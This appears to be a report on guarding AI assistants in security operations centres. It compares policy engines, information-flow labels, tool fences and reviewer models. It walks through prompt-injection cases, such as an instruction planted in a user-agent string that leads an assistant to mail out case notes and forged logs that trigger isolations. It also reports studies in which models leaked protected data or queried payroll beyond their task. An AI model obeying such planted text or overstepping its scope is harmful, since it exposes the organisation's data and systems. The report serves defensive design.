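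However, the policy in this test authorised only reading. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, since many of them required the model to write data. About half of the new failures occurred because the policy refused a patient registration in the medical tasks. Telecoms tasks rarely required changes, and their legitimate success rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. An assistant that only searches logs resembles the telecoms case, but one that isolates machines needs permission to make changes, so attack rates measured under a read-only policy overstate how safe it would be.

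### Agent-Lock's rules for a SOC

LEANGUARD's tests did not include security operations. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes Agent-Lock, a policy layer designed for security operations. Agent-Lock treats the assistant as an untrusted operator and returns a verdict of allow, block or escalate.

Agent-Lock consults an asset register, which places each machine in a tier from 0 to 3, and records of user roles, maintenance windows, approved changes, network dependencies and how far to trust each source of evidence. These other records let it distinguish a server that is busy because of an attack from one running a scheduled backup.

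Checking happens in three stages. The first removes or neutralises instruction-like text in fields such as the user-agent string, and tags each field with its origin. The second checks the proposed action and its evidence against the rules. The third checks the action together with earlier ones, because a series of acceptable steps can together cause an outage.

Action budgets, which belong to the third stage, limit how many disruptive actions the assistant may take against given machines or accounts in a given period. Suppose the assistant may isolate two of the finance department's machines an hour. An attacker who plants the same instruction in records from 30 of its workstations could then take at most two of them offline each hour. The attacker could also use up the budget on healthy machines, so that the next infected one has to wait for a person.

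Agent-Lock also escalates when there are more than three medium-risk actions in under 60 seconds. This catches a burst, but an assistant that acted once every 25 seconds would never trigger it. Catching slower sequences requires budgets that cover hours or days.

The reachability check uses a map of what the SOC depends on, including the servers that collect logs, the EDR management system and the service that verifies identities. Before allowing an action, Agent-Lock predicts its effect on the network and blocks it if any of these would be cut off. Suppose an attacker plants the log collector's address in a record, describing it as the source of the attack, and the assistant requests `block_address` for it. The block would cut the SOC off from the logs that server collects. A rule about isolation would miss this request because it doesn't isolate a machine, but the reachability check should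 stop it if the map is accurate.

Addington recommends handling the rules like program code, with colleagues reviewing each change, replaying old cases through the new version before using it, and giving emergency rules an expiry date. Agent-Lock records which version of the policy produced each decision. If a server is wrongly cut off, the SOC can then check whether that version was correct, which is easier than finding out why a language model produced a particular request.

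### The Tier 0 theorem

Addington proves that Agent-Lock never executes an action that disrupts a Tier 0 asset, even when an attacker has tampered with a log record. The proof relies on one rule, which blocks any disruptive action whose target is in Tier 0, and on three assumptions:

- **A1:** the register labels Tier 0 assets correctly, and Agent-Lock treats any unknown asset as Tier 0.
- **A2:** the tools do what the model of the system predicts, with no other side effects.
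- **A3:** the attacker can alter at most one of the log records used in a decision, and cannot change Agent-Lock's code or the asset register.

A forged record may change what the model proposes, but the rule depends only on the type of action and its target. If the target is DC-01, it blocks the action whatever the logs contain. This reasoning would hold even if the attacker had forged every record, so the limit of one forged record is stricter than necessary.

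In other respects the theorem covers less than its name suggests, because the rule tests an action's target and an outage depends on the action's effects. Isolating a Tier 1 server that DC-01 relies on could disrupt DC-01 even though the action doesn't name it, and only assumption A2 or the reachability check addresses that case. Addington's examples of disruptive actions are isolating a host, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access rules. If a SOC copies that list, the rule won't stop a firewall block on a domain controller's address.

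The theorem also does not protect ordinary machines, so a planted sentence could still cause every workstation in finance to be isolated, if the budget and the other rules allow it. A1 relies heavily on the register, which is often out of date.

### The 50-case test

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 artificial incidents, running each five times. He took network traffic from Bot-IoT, a public research dataset, and placed it in simulated SIEM records. Twenty incidents were clear threats that called for action, fifteen were unusual but harmless, ten contained prompt injections, and five used forged logs to implicate the organisation's own machines. He tested GPT-4 alone, then with a check on the format of its requests, and then with Agent-Lock.

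| Result | GPT-4 alone | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action completed on clear threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations on harmless events | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations on injected and forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

A violation means the assistant carried out a destructive or incorrect action. Agent-Lock's rules stopped all of the measured violations, including those that the model's own errors caused on harmless events. Agent-Lock also wrongly refused 6% of valid actions and added an average of 54 milliseconds per check, about 1 to 3% of the two to five seconds that GPT-4 took to respond.

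The evidence for this trade-off is weak. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models resist prompt injection much better, so a current assistant would probably produce fewer violations for the rules to stop. The incidents are also few and synthetic. Zero violations in the 75 runs with hostile or forged logs would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4% at 95% confidence. If the five runs of each incident tended to give the same result, there are effectively only 15 observations, and the limit rises to about 18%.

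The experiment also measured only the second stage, which checks individual actions. The results therefore provide no evidence about the budgets or the reachability check, the parts that most clearly distinguish Agent-Lock from a general rule checker. They also omit the number of escalations, which matters because a system that sent every difficult case to an analyst would score zero violations too.

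Some of the percentages are hard to reconstruct. Fifteen harmless events with five runs each make 75 runs, and no whole number of violations out of 75 rounds to 14% or 10%. The same is true of the 22% and 18% for hostile and forged logs, unless Addington averaged the separate rates for those two groups. He does not publish the raw counts.

A larger problem is that a separate experiment on the ten injection cases seems inconsistent with the format-only setup's 18% violation rate. In that experiment, 8 of 10 injections succeeded with the check on the source of the evidence switched off, and none succeeded with it on. Addington explains that the engine approved the requests because they were well formed. The format-only setup also lacked a source check, and if eight injections had succeeded in all five runs, they alone would have produced 40 violations in 75 runs, or 53%. The figures could agree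 if the injection experiment counted an injection as successful when it worked in at least one of several runs, but the paper gives no such definition.

### Who names the evidence?

The source check in the published sample code has a weakness. Before allowing a firewall block, the code looks up how far to trust the source of the evidence, but it takes the source's name from `preconditions`, a request field that the model itself fills in. A model that has followed the sentence in the user-agent string could name the EDR platform, a trusted source, and the code would look up that platform's score.

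The request format also includes a reference to a specific log record. An enforcement point could fetch that record itself, confirm that it exists and supports the claim, and read the source from it. LEANGUARD does roughly this by deriving its facts from the real system. Agent-Lock's first stage tags each field with its origin, so a full implementation could use those tags, but the sample code does not.

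The sample functions also return "allow" when their own tests do not apply, although Addington describes the system as deny by default. The function that protects Tier 0 covers only shutdowns and isolation, and the function that checks sources covers only firewall blocks. On their own, the functions would let the assistant revoke any user's access. Another part of the system may deny such calls by default, but an organisation that copied the functions would need to add that rule.

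Agent-Lock also adjusts its trust in each source after every incident. Trust is a number τ between 0 and 1, and the update is:

new τ = (1 − η) × old τ + η × (1 if the outcome was good, 0 if it was bad)

The rate η sets how quickly trust changes. With η = 0.2, a source whose trust starts at 0.60 rises to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 = 0.68 after one good outcome and to 0.744 after a second. If the SOC requires 0.70 before it allows a disruptive action, two good outcomes are enough. A bad outcome would then lower the source's trust to about 0.595.

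Addington proves that these updates cannot weaken the protection of Tier 0, and that a bad outcome can only reduce the set of other actions the system allows. Good outcomes enlarge that set, so an attacker can earn trust. The score belongs to a combination of source and field, such as the proxy's user-agent strings, not to whoever wrote a particular entry. An attacker could send crude malicious traffic from disposable addresses, let the assistant block them correctly, and so raise the score for the field. The next entry could name an address that the company needs. Honest entries by other people would also raise the score.

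A SOC could close this route by capping how much it trusts any field that outsiders can write, however reliable that field has been. Evidence from the user-agent string could then prompt an investigation but could not justify a disruptive action by itself.

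## Rules for what the assistant may read and send out

The rules described so far mostly protect machines. A checker can decide whether the assistant may isolate the server DC-01 by looking it up in a register. A request to `send_report` is harder to judge because whether it leaks data depends on what the assistant read beforehand.

Suppose the SOC approves tools by name, and its list includes `read_case_notes` and `send_report`. If the assistant follows the instruction in FIN-22's user-agent string, it calls these two tools in that order. Both are on the list, so the attacker receives the case notes. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) make the same point about an email tool in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. An email that draws only on a public document may be safe, but one that draws on both an untrusted document and a confidential file may not be.

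Removing either tool would stop the leak, but the assistant could then no longer do much of its job. The SOC can instead limit what retrieval returns, since the assistant cannot leak text it never received. It can also check what each outgoing message draws on and who will get it.

### Filtering before the model reads

The assistant's account needs broad access because it serves the whole SOC. If nothing else limits its searches, a junior analyst could ask about an internal investigation and get a summary of files she has no right to open. Permission-aware retrieval prevents this by applying the rights of the person the assistant is working for. The search service removes documents that person may not read before the harness adds anything to the model's input.

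If the filter runs after a restricted document is already in the text the model uses to generate its answer, protection again depends on the model. The same filter also has to cover summaries, search indexes and other material derived from documents. Otherwise, people who cannot open a restricted case could still receive a summary of it.

A user's access rights are often broader than one task requires. In Patel's account of the assistant that queried payroll data during a phishing investigation, a senior analyst might well have been allowed to see that data for other reasons. A SOC can therefore also limit retrieval by case. For example, the assistant working on FIN-22 might be allowed to search records about that workstation, its user and any machine that the EDR platform shows in contact with it, but need approval to search anything else. The SOC could also limit retrieval by classification,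 so that an assistant cleared only for "internal" documents can't read "restricted" ones. Limits that are too tight can hide a second infected machine, so the assistant needs a way to request more access.

What an assistant writes to stored memory also needs controls. If it saves the claim that FIN-22's traffic was part of an approved test, it may retrieve that claim in a later investigation as something the SOC already knows. By then the original log record may be gone. A person should review such notes before the assistant can reuse them, and each note should include its source.

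### The Security Context

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) combines these limits in a design for the SOCs of financial institutions. The runtime is the harness for all the agents. It creates a record called the Security Context whenever a chat message, an alert or a scheduled job starts work.

The record identifies the organisation, the user and the user's role. It sets the scope of the data and the classification level, and lists the tools and document collections the assistant may use. It also gives how the work began and when the permission expires. The record cannot change during a workflow, though a component may pass on a narrower version. The schema requires a user identity, but Fatouros and colleagues don't explain whose identity an automatic alert should carry.

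For FIN-22, the record might allow `search_logs`, `read_case_notes` and two collections, one of endpoint cases and one of playbooks. If the model requests a document from the HR collection, the runtime refuses and logs which limit the request broke. The runtime makes such checks at eight points:

- when it starts an agent
- when it retrieves documents
- when it queries a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts
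- when it calls a tool
- when it reads or writes memory
- when it produces a finding
- when it produces a report
- when it shows something on screen

If the Security Context is missing at any of these points, the runtime blocks the operation. A bug that loses the Security Context between two components therefore stops the work, whereas a careless design might let it continue with the full rights of the assistant's account. A separate organisation profile, with asset descriptions and escalation contacts, goes into the model's prompt but cannot grant permissions. Adding "the assistant may read payroll" to that profile would change the prompt but not what the runtime allows.

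The design also sorts actions into three review tiers.

| Tier | Actions | Required first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage, summaries, searches within the allowed scope | Nothing |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment, draft notices to a regulator | An analyst countersigns |
| 3 | Severe, hard-to-reverse or customer-affecting actions | A named person approves and records the reason |

In an example from Fatouros and colleagues, an email that appears to impersonate a client requests a transfer of €184,000. The assistant rates the severity as medium, with a confidence of 0.71, and recommends holding the payment. The recommendation goes to Tier 2, so the workflow stops until an analyst countersigns. However, holding the payment also affects a customer, which would put it in Tier 3. A SOC that adopted these tiers would need to define them more precisely.

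A more serious weakness is that the main agent, which coordinates the others, chooses the tier based on the type of action, severity, confidence and reversibility. This leaves escalation to a model that planted text may have misled. A fixed table that assigns tiers by tool and target would avoid this.

Fatouros and colleagues require at least Tier 2 review for memory writes that affect later reasoning, to protect against poisoned reference material. But when a threat intelligence feed changes, the runtime refreshes its search index at Tier 1, without review, so an attacker who got text into a feed could reach the assistant that way. They acknowledge that the Security Context does not stop attacks inside the permitted scope, and rely on injection detectors and human review for those.

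Fatouros and colleagues have not yet carried out their evaluation plan for the design, and they claim no production validation. The plan calls for six tasks on one workstation with a fixed set of artificial or anonymised data, using at least three model setups. To pass, the runtime must refuse and log every out-of-scope request in the test suite and score at least 0.9 out of 1 on a measure of how accurately it assigns review tiers. Passing would show that the checks work as specified, but the plan includes no test with planted instructions in documents the assistant is allowed to read.

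The Security Context also has no field for recipients. A format check on a `send_report` call can confirm that the recipient is a valid address, or one on an approved list, but not that the recipient may receive that report's contents.

### The right to read and the right to send

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish between these two rights. Each session gave a model an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The model had to fill in a tool call for a neutral product offer, which needed none of these values. A memo in the same text applied one of six levels of pressure to include them, from empty form fields to an order attributed to a compliance manager. The privacy policy had four levels, from no visible rule to an explicit ban that outranked any memo. Five models each went through all 24 combinations, for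 a total of 120 sessions.

In 60 sessions the model copied at least one protected value into the call, and these calls contained an average of 3.25 of the four values. Written rules reduced leaks, but the improvement depended on the model. The share of sessions with a leak fell from 66.7% with no visible rule to 26.7% with the strictest one. Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Overall, models leaked in 40 of the 90 sessions with a visible rule.

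The experiment used one artificial task and ran each combination once per model, so it cannot rank the models reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest leak rate, at 20.8%, but only 14 of its 24 responses contained a call that the test software could read and check for leaks. The Claude models tested were older than Opus 5. Dong and colleagues captured the calls locally without sending any data out, so they measured what models propose to send, not completed theft.

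Monitoring the models' explanations would have missed many of the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and none of their responses discussed making an exception to the policy. A check therefore has to examine the call's arguments. Dong and colleagues propose that it consider the value, its source, the task's purpose, the recipient and the field that would carry the value. For example, a customer's phone number might be allowed in the contact field of a breach notice but not in the comments field of a supplier's support form.

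Dong and colleagues' monitor compares each tool call's arguments with the protected values it knows about, and with registered conversions such as an income bracket turned into a product tier. In a replay of 12 existing sessions, it blocked all 12 forbidden calls. In a second check, it blocked nine forbidden calls and let three permitted ones through. These replays confirm that the code works, but they don't measure how it would perform on new calls. They state that the monitor can't track arbitrary paraphrases. For example, if a profile lists a 47-year-old nurse, a comment about "a hospital worker in her late forties" would get past it.

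### How labels combine

Information-flow control handles paraphrased data by tracking where text came from instead of looking for known values. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything computed from it inherits that label. If the model has processed a nurse's profile, the software treats whatever the model writes next as derived from that profile, however it is worded.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define two kinds of label that suit a SOC. One lists everyone who may read the data, and the other lists everyone who could have written it. When software merges two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

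readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x* + *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

When two pieces of data are combined, only people allowed to read both may read the result. Anyone who could have written either piece is listed as a possible writer of the result, because they could have influenced it. As data is combined, the list of readers therefore stays the same or shrinks, while the list of writers stays the same or grows.

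Two rules can decide whether the assistant may send a message. Everyone who will receive the message must be on its list of readers, and no untrusted text may have influenced the decision to send it. With only the reader rule, planted text could still trigger a message, though only to people on the list. With only the trust rule, the assistant could send confidential data to the wrong person if a trusted user requested it.

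### A report for a supplier

Suppose the program that FIN-22 ran turns out to be a software updater from an outside supplier, and an analyst asks the assistant to report the problem to the supplier. The assistant drafts the report using customer records that were open on the workstation, the EDR platform's record of the connection, and a threat intelligence report marked TLP:AMBER.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of sharing labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. TLP:AMBER lets recipients share information on a need-to-know basis within their own organisation and with its clients. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. A supplier is not a client in this sense. The SOC could give the three sources these labels:

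| Source | May read it | Could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | SOC, privacy office | Staff, customers |
| TLP:AMBER report | SOC, IT operations, clients | Intelligence provider |
| Connection record | SOC, IT operations, supplier | Company's sensors, attacker |
| **Merged report** | **SOC** | **All of these** |

The supplier is not on the merged report's list of permitted readers, so the enforcement point blocks the report from being sent to the supplier. It would also block sending the report to IT operations, which is allowed to read two of the sources but not the customer records.

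Asking the model to delete the customers' names from the draft would not change this result, because the model would still be writing from text that includes the records, and the new draft would inherit their label. The SOC should start a fresh session that retrieves only what the supplier needs: the product and version from the company's software inventory, and the time and destination address from the connection record. With the inventory entry also labelled as readable by the supplier, the labels on all the sources now allow the draft to be sent.

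The export rules for this case could then make three tests:

- **Recipient:** the address comes from the company's register of suppliers, and everyone who will receive the message may read every source.
- **Purpose:** the case contains an open task to report a fault to this supplier.
- **Content:** the message has four fields, for product, version, time and address, and no free text.

The second version passes all three. The fixed fields also leave no room for the sentence planted in the user-agent string.

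If the SOC knew the address was suspicious only because of the TLP:AMBER report, singling it out could still reveal part of that report to the supplier. The labels would not show this risk, since the address itself comes from the company's own records. The SOC could ask the intelligence provider for permission, which FIRST requires before anyone shares information more widely than its label allows.

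The same tests have to cover every route by which text can leave, including routes that don't look like messages. In June 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outside email cause the assistant to leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. The data would leave when the application handled the assistant's answer, so a rule on email tools alone would not have stopped it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers were affected.

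### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what planted text can influence by making the plan before the assistant reads any untrusted material. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its design. It works in four steps:

1. A privileged model takes the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
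2. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and returns its answers in a fixed format.
3. The software that runs the plan attaches a label to every value, recording its source and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks the labels of the arguments.

Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of FIN-22's alerts to be sent to the case owner. The plan is to search the logs, have the quarantined model summarize the results, look up the owner and send the summary. The planted sentence can distort the summary, but it cannot add a tool call to the plan or change the recipient. This approach suits routine reports better than open investigations, where each search depends on what the last one found.

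Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines planted attacks with ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office software. The figure is second-hand, and their reference for it leads to a different paper. They also point out that CaMeL does not inspect the final answer. Its summary of a document might therefore repeat a planted instruction to forward a file to an outside address, and a person might follow it. Each tool also has its own policy function, so a large organisation with hundreds of tools would have to keep hundreds of functions consistent.

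*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) mathematically analyses a simplified model of this design. CaMeL-style labels stopped private values from being sent out, whatever the quarantined model did, although in that example they also blocked the honest reply. The labels did not track decisions based on private data, so those decisions could still leak information. For example, if a plan sends one of two harmless messages depending on the quarantined model's yes-or-no answer about private notes, the choice of message reveals something about the notes. Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode and has not yet analysed a stricter mode that also labels such decisions and is meant to close this gap.

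### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built FIDES to let the model keep planning as it goes. The main risk in doing so is that a single log search can fill the model's text with untrusted material, after which the trust rule would block every important call. FIDES avoids this by hiding such material from the main model:

1. A tool returns its results with a label on each field, or one label for the whole result.
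2. If adding a field would make the main model's text less trusted or more confidential, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can use the name in a later tool call, and FIDES inserts the content just before the call runs.
4. If the model needs to know something about the content, it can put a question to a second model that has no tools. That model's answer must fit a format chosen in advance, and it goes into a new variable.
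5. FIDES checks the labels against the policy before each tool call.

On FIN-22, the main model would receive the timestamps and process names that the SOC trusts, but the user-agent string would stay in a variable. The second model could write a summary that includes the string. Without processing that summary, the main model could then pass it to `send_report` with a recipient taken from the case file. The policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in the body of the message.

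FIDES also considers how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer holds one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the main model use it even when it comes from untrusted text. In a SOC, though, that answer might be a false verdict on an alert.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. The security therefore came from the checks, and the variables let the assistant do more work while the checks were on. With policies enforced, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic design when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using the reasoning model o1. Both models are now old, and a newer one might complete a different share of tasks.

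The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. An attacker who can observe the sequence of tool calls may still learn something about the data from the decisions behind those calls. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee because it would essentially prevent the assistant from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read something confidential.

### Rules over the history of a case

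Palumbo and colleagues add checks from outside, without redesigning the assistant. Their monitor, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result as an event, and notes which earlier events each one may depend on. Before an important call runs, FORGE checks this history against rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A SOC could write a rule against leaks like this:

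```
Tainted(x) :- WrittenByOutsider(x).
Tainted(x) :- Used(x, y), Tainted(y).
Private(x) :- MarkedConfidential(x).
Private(x) :- Used(x, y), Private(y).
Deny(x)    :- SendsOutside(x), Tainted(x), Private(x).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line marks an event as tainted if an outsider wrote it. The second marks an event as tainted if it used a tainted event. Because this rule refers to itself, it works over any number of steps. The next two lines do the same for confidential data, and the last blocks a message to an outsider if it depends on both tainted and confidential data.

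In the attack on FIN-22, the log record is tainted and the case notes are private. The model has both in its context when it requests `send_report`, so the request carries both marks and FORGE refuses it. If the assistant had read only the case notes, this rule would let it email them to any outsider, because the notes aren't tainted. A SOC would need to add the reader rule to prevent such honest mistakes.

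FORGE treats a model's output as dependent on all the text the model received. This rule is cautious, but it prevents an assistant that has read both the logs and the case notes from sending anything outside, even a harmless confirmation. Recording dependencies is more useful when several agents share the work, because an agent that never received the tainted text can still act.

In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials despite a written instruction against leaks. FORGE prevented the leak in all five trials under each of three policy setups. Another test shows that FORGE can also control what agents read. Agents in a drug-safety system needed a supervisor's approval before querying an official database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it.

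Palumbo and colleagues compared FIDES's policy on AgentDojo with one of their own, which permits a call if the user asked for its effect and the origin of its target meets certain rules. The main comparison used GPT-4o, and the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Setup | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 14.1% | 83.7% |
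| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

These attack rates include some attempts that FORGE blocked. When Palumbo and colleagues counted those as failed attacks, the rates fell to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks were in the assistant's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. The low completion rate for FIDES's policy probably understates how many tasks the full FIDES system would complete, because the test ran the policy on AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without the hidden variables that let FIDES continue after reading untrusted text.

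### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

A capability monitor follows a simpler rule. It keeps a list of tools the assistant may use and removes the dangerous ones as soon as the assistant reads anything untrusted. Dongol calls this a fence. When `search_logs` returns its first record from FIN-22, the monitor would withdraw `send_report`, so the assistant could not use it even if it followed the planted sentence.

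Dongol judges such a monitor by comparing the assistant with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted text. The real assistant is secure relative to the imaginary one if an attacker cannot use it to tell apart any secrets that the imaginary one would keep indistinguishable. Suppose a SOC automatically sends the case status to anyone who reports a phishing email. An injection that triggers this message reveals only what an honest report would have revealed, but one that adds the case notes reveals more.

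Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan secure in this sense if it permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could call. The proof assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing, and cannot see refused calls, because refusals can themselves reveal information. It also assumes that each injection triggers at most one call, and that the moments at which the model obeys do not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified them.

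If the plan itself withdraws the tools, but only after the model has read the untrusted text, an injected call can run first. Restoring `send_report` later is safe only in a new session without the old text, because the model could otherwise obey an instruction it read earlier. If a person approves the tool in general, an injected call can use up the approval before the intended call runs. Approving the exact message prevents this, provided the attacker cannot observe when it is sent.

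The theorem covers only part of a SOC's work. It requires a trusted planner to fix the plan before the assistant reads untrusted text, and it excludes agents whose model chooses every call. The triage loop on FIN-22 is such an agent, so the proof fits a playbook that uses a model for a few steps better than an open investigation. The theorem also covers only leaks, so an assistant could satisfy it and still isolate a healthy server.

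A fence also greatly restricts an assistant in a SOC, because nearly all SOC work starts with text that an attacker could have written. If even the alert contains such text, the assistant loses `send_report` before its first search. It can still investigate and show its findings to an analyst, but a second session, which receives only the fields the analyst has approved, has to send the report.

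## The view that a second model or a person must review requests

Fixed rules can't settle every request in advance. LAB-9, the machine missing from the asset register, might be a new laptop or an intruder's device. The contractor the SOC hired last week may not yet be on the list of approved recipients. A rule can refuse or allow such requests, but someone who knows the case could decide each one properly in a minute or two.

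Supporters of review want a reviewer other than the assistant to judge its requests. The assistant is unreliable at checking its own requests, because whatever misled it into making a bad one will probably mislead it again during the check. Some designers use a second language model as the reviewer, and others use a person. Many systems use both, so in practice designers disagree about which requests each should review and what should happen when a reviewer's decision conflicts with the policy.

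### What a second model can add

A second model can use information that nobody has turned into a rule. Suppose the assistant on FIN-22 asks to send its report to the contractor. The enforcement point passes the request to a second model, along with the analyst's original task and the staff's case notes. The notes name the contractor's company, and the recipient's address belongs to that company, so the second model approves the request. A fixed policy would approve it only if someone had already registered the contractor in the field that the rule tests.

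A reviewer can also notice a permitted request that does not fit the task. The assistant in Patel's account had access to the payroll data it queried, so a rule on access rights would have allowed the queries. But its task was to investigate a phishing email, and a reviewer who compared the queries with that task would have had a good reason to stop them.

The other argument for having a model review requests is that it answers in seconds and can work around the clock. According to Mynavi News, Microsoft reasons that security staff can hardly check every warning once a company runs thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents. Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, told customers that the company already operates "in a world of hundreds of thousands of agents", Help Net Security reports.

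### Guardian Agents and Dynamic Permissions

Microsoft announced its Guardian Agents on 19 October 2026 as an extension of Perception. In Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026), the company had described Perception as three teams of agents: red agents simulate attacks, blue agents detect and triage threats, and green agents fix the problems. Guardian Agents apply the same approach to the AI agents that a company runs itself. They work with three other new features:

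- Dynamic Permissions is Microsoft's name for its expiring, single-task permissions. The employee behind the agent keeps their usual access.
- Dynamic Agent Risk produces the continuous risk score. It considers how the agent is configured, what it can reach, how much damage it could do and whether its actions are drifting from what the user intended.
- Dynamic Conditional Access restricts the agent as the score rises. Besides blocking writes, it can cut network connections, demand a person's approval or stop the agent completely.

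The Guardian Agents investigate why the risk changed, then recommend a restriction or apply it themselves. Help Net Security gives the example of an expense-processing agent that finds suspicious instructions in a document and then attempts something unrelated. The system could remove its permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. Similarly, if the assistant on FIN-22 tried to email the case notes to an unknown address, it might lose `send_report` but keep `search_logs`.

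Accounts differ somewhat on how much the Guardian Agents do on their own. The Indian Express describes agents that supervise every action of every other agent. Mynavi News says they take over part of the monitoring and response, while people set the policies and approval conditions and lead on important decisions. Both accounts could be true if the agents watch every action but respond to only some. Neither outlet reports how often the Guardian Agents miss a harmful action or restrict a harmless one.

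Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, argued for the product by writing that frontier models cannot be trusted "regardless of their origin" and that agents will "collaborate and collude with other agents". Guardian Agents are AI agents too, so both warnings should apply to them. TechRadar, citing Abdo's blog post, reports that Microsoft's answer to this problem is to surround unpredictable models with deterministic controls, independent evidence and containment boundaries.

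This answer is convincing as long as a Guardian Agent can only take permissions away. If planted text fools the agent, it fails to stop an action that the policy already allowed, so the SOC is no worse off than without it. An attacker could still cause disruption by planting text that makes the assistant's behaviour look suspicious, and the SOC might then lose its assistant in the middle of the attack.

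### AgentGuard's three checks

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, combine rules, a model's judgement and manual review in one open-source system. About ten lines of code connect an existing agent to a small client program, which sits between the agent and its tools. The client sends each tool call to a separate control server and carries out the server's decision. One server can handle agents on many machines. It has three ways to inspect a call:

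- Rules test the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the target address and what has already happened in the session.
- A language model assesses the call, using a prompt that the organisation can adapt to its own needs.
- A person reviews the call in a web interface that shows which rules it matched.

A SOC could allow all log searches by rule, have the model review requests to isolate ordinary workstations, and send anything that affects a server to a person. The written policy determines when a person reviews a call. Luo and colleagues contrast this with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that involves a person only when the language model requests it.

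Luo and colleagues report no measurements, so the paper does not show how often the model's verdicts are right. The agent also sends the server its own identity, role and trust level. A SOC should have the server look these up in its own records where possible, for the same reason that Agent-Lock should not let the model name its own evidence.

### When a reviewer can overrule the policy

A reviewer and a fixed policy will sometimes disagree, so the designer has to decide which takes precedence. Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent is a Microsoft assistant for keeping cloud services running. It isn't a SOC product, but it shows what can happen when the reviewer takes precedence over the policy.

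Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes rules that administrators can write to deny a tool, allow it, or ask a user first. Hooks, which are scripts or language models acting as judges, rank above these rules and evaluate each call in context. The agent also runs in either Review mode, where it pauses for approval, or Autonomous mode, where it approves the request itself.

| Hook | Policy | Mode | Result |
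|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | Either | **Runs** |
| Deny | Allow | Either | Blocked |
| No opinion | Ask | Review | Waits for a user |
| No opinion | Ask | Autonomous | **Runs** |
| No opinion | No matching rule, no approval required by default | Either | **Runs** |

In the first row, a customer-written hook overrides even an agent-wide ban. Microsoft limits the danger by letting only administrators create hooks, logging every override, and preventing its own built-in hooks from overriding such bans. The feature is also useful, since an administrator might ban all deletions and then write a script that permits them in a test environment.

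A script of that kind is just another fixed rule. But if the hook is a language model, text that leads the model to approve a request can enable a tool the administrator has banned everywhere. The log would record the override only after the tool had run.

A safer design always takes the stricter of the policy's verdict and the second model's, where "deny" is stricter than "escalate" and "escalate" is stricter than "allow". The second model can then stop or delay a call that the policy allows, but it can't release one that the policy forbids. Exceptions have to go into the policy itself, where a colleague can review them.

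Anyone who copies the design also inherits the behavior in the last two rows. An "ask" rule provides no human review in Autonomous mode, and a tool that matches no rule runs unless something else requires approval, whereas Cedar would deny it. An administrator cannot reproduce Cedar's default by denying every tool and then allowing a few, because a deny rule overrides any allow rule. An allow rule does override an "ask" rule, so setting "ask" for every tool and then allowing a few comes closer, provided the agent stays in Review mode.

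### What independence requires

Adding a second model reduces risk only to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first. Suppose planted text misleads the assistant in 2% of cases, and the second model wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, harm gets through in:

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of cases

Now suppose that text which has already misled the assistant also misleads the second model 60% of the time. The combined rate is then 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2%, and the reviewer stops only 40% of the attacks that misled the assistant. These percentages are invented, but they show why a reviewer's average error rate is of little use to a SOC, which needs to know the reviewer's error rate on requests where the assistant has already gone wrong.

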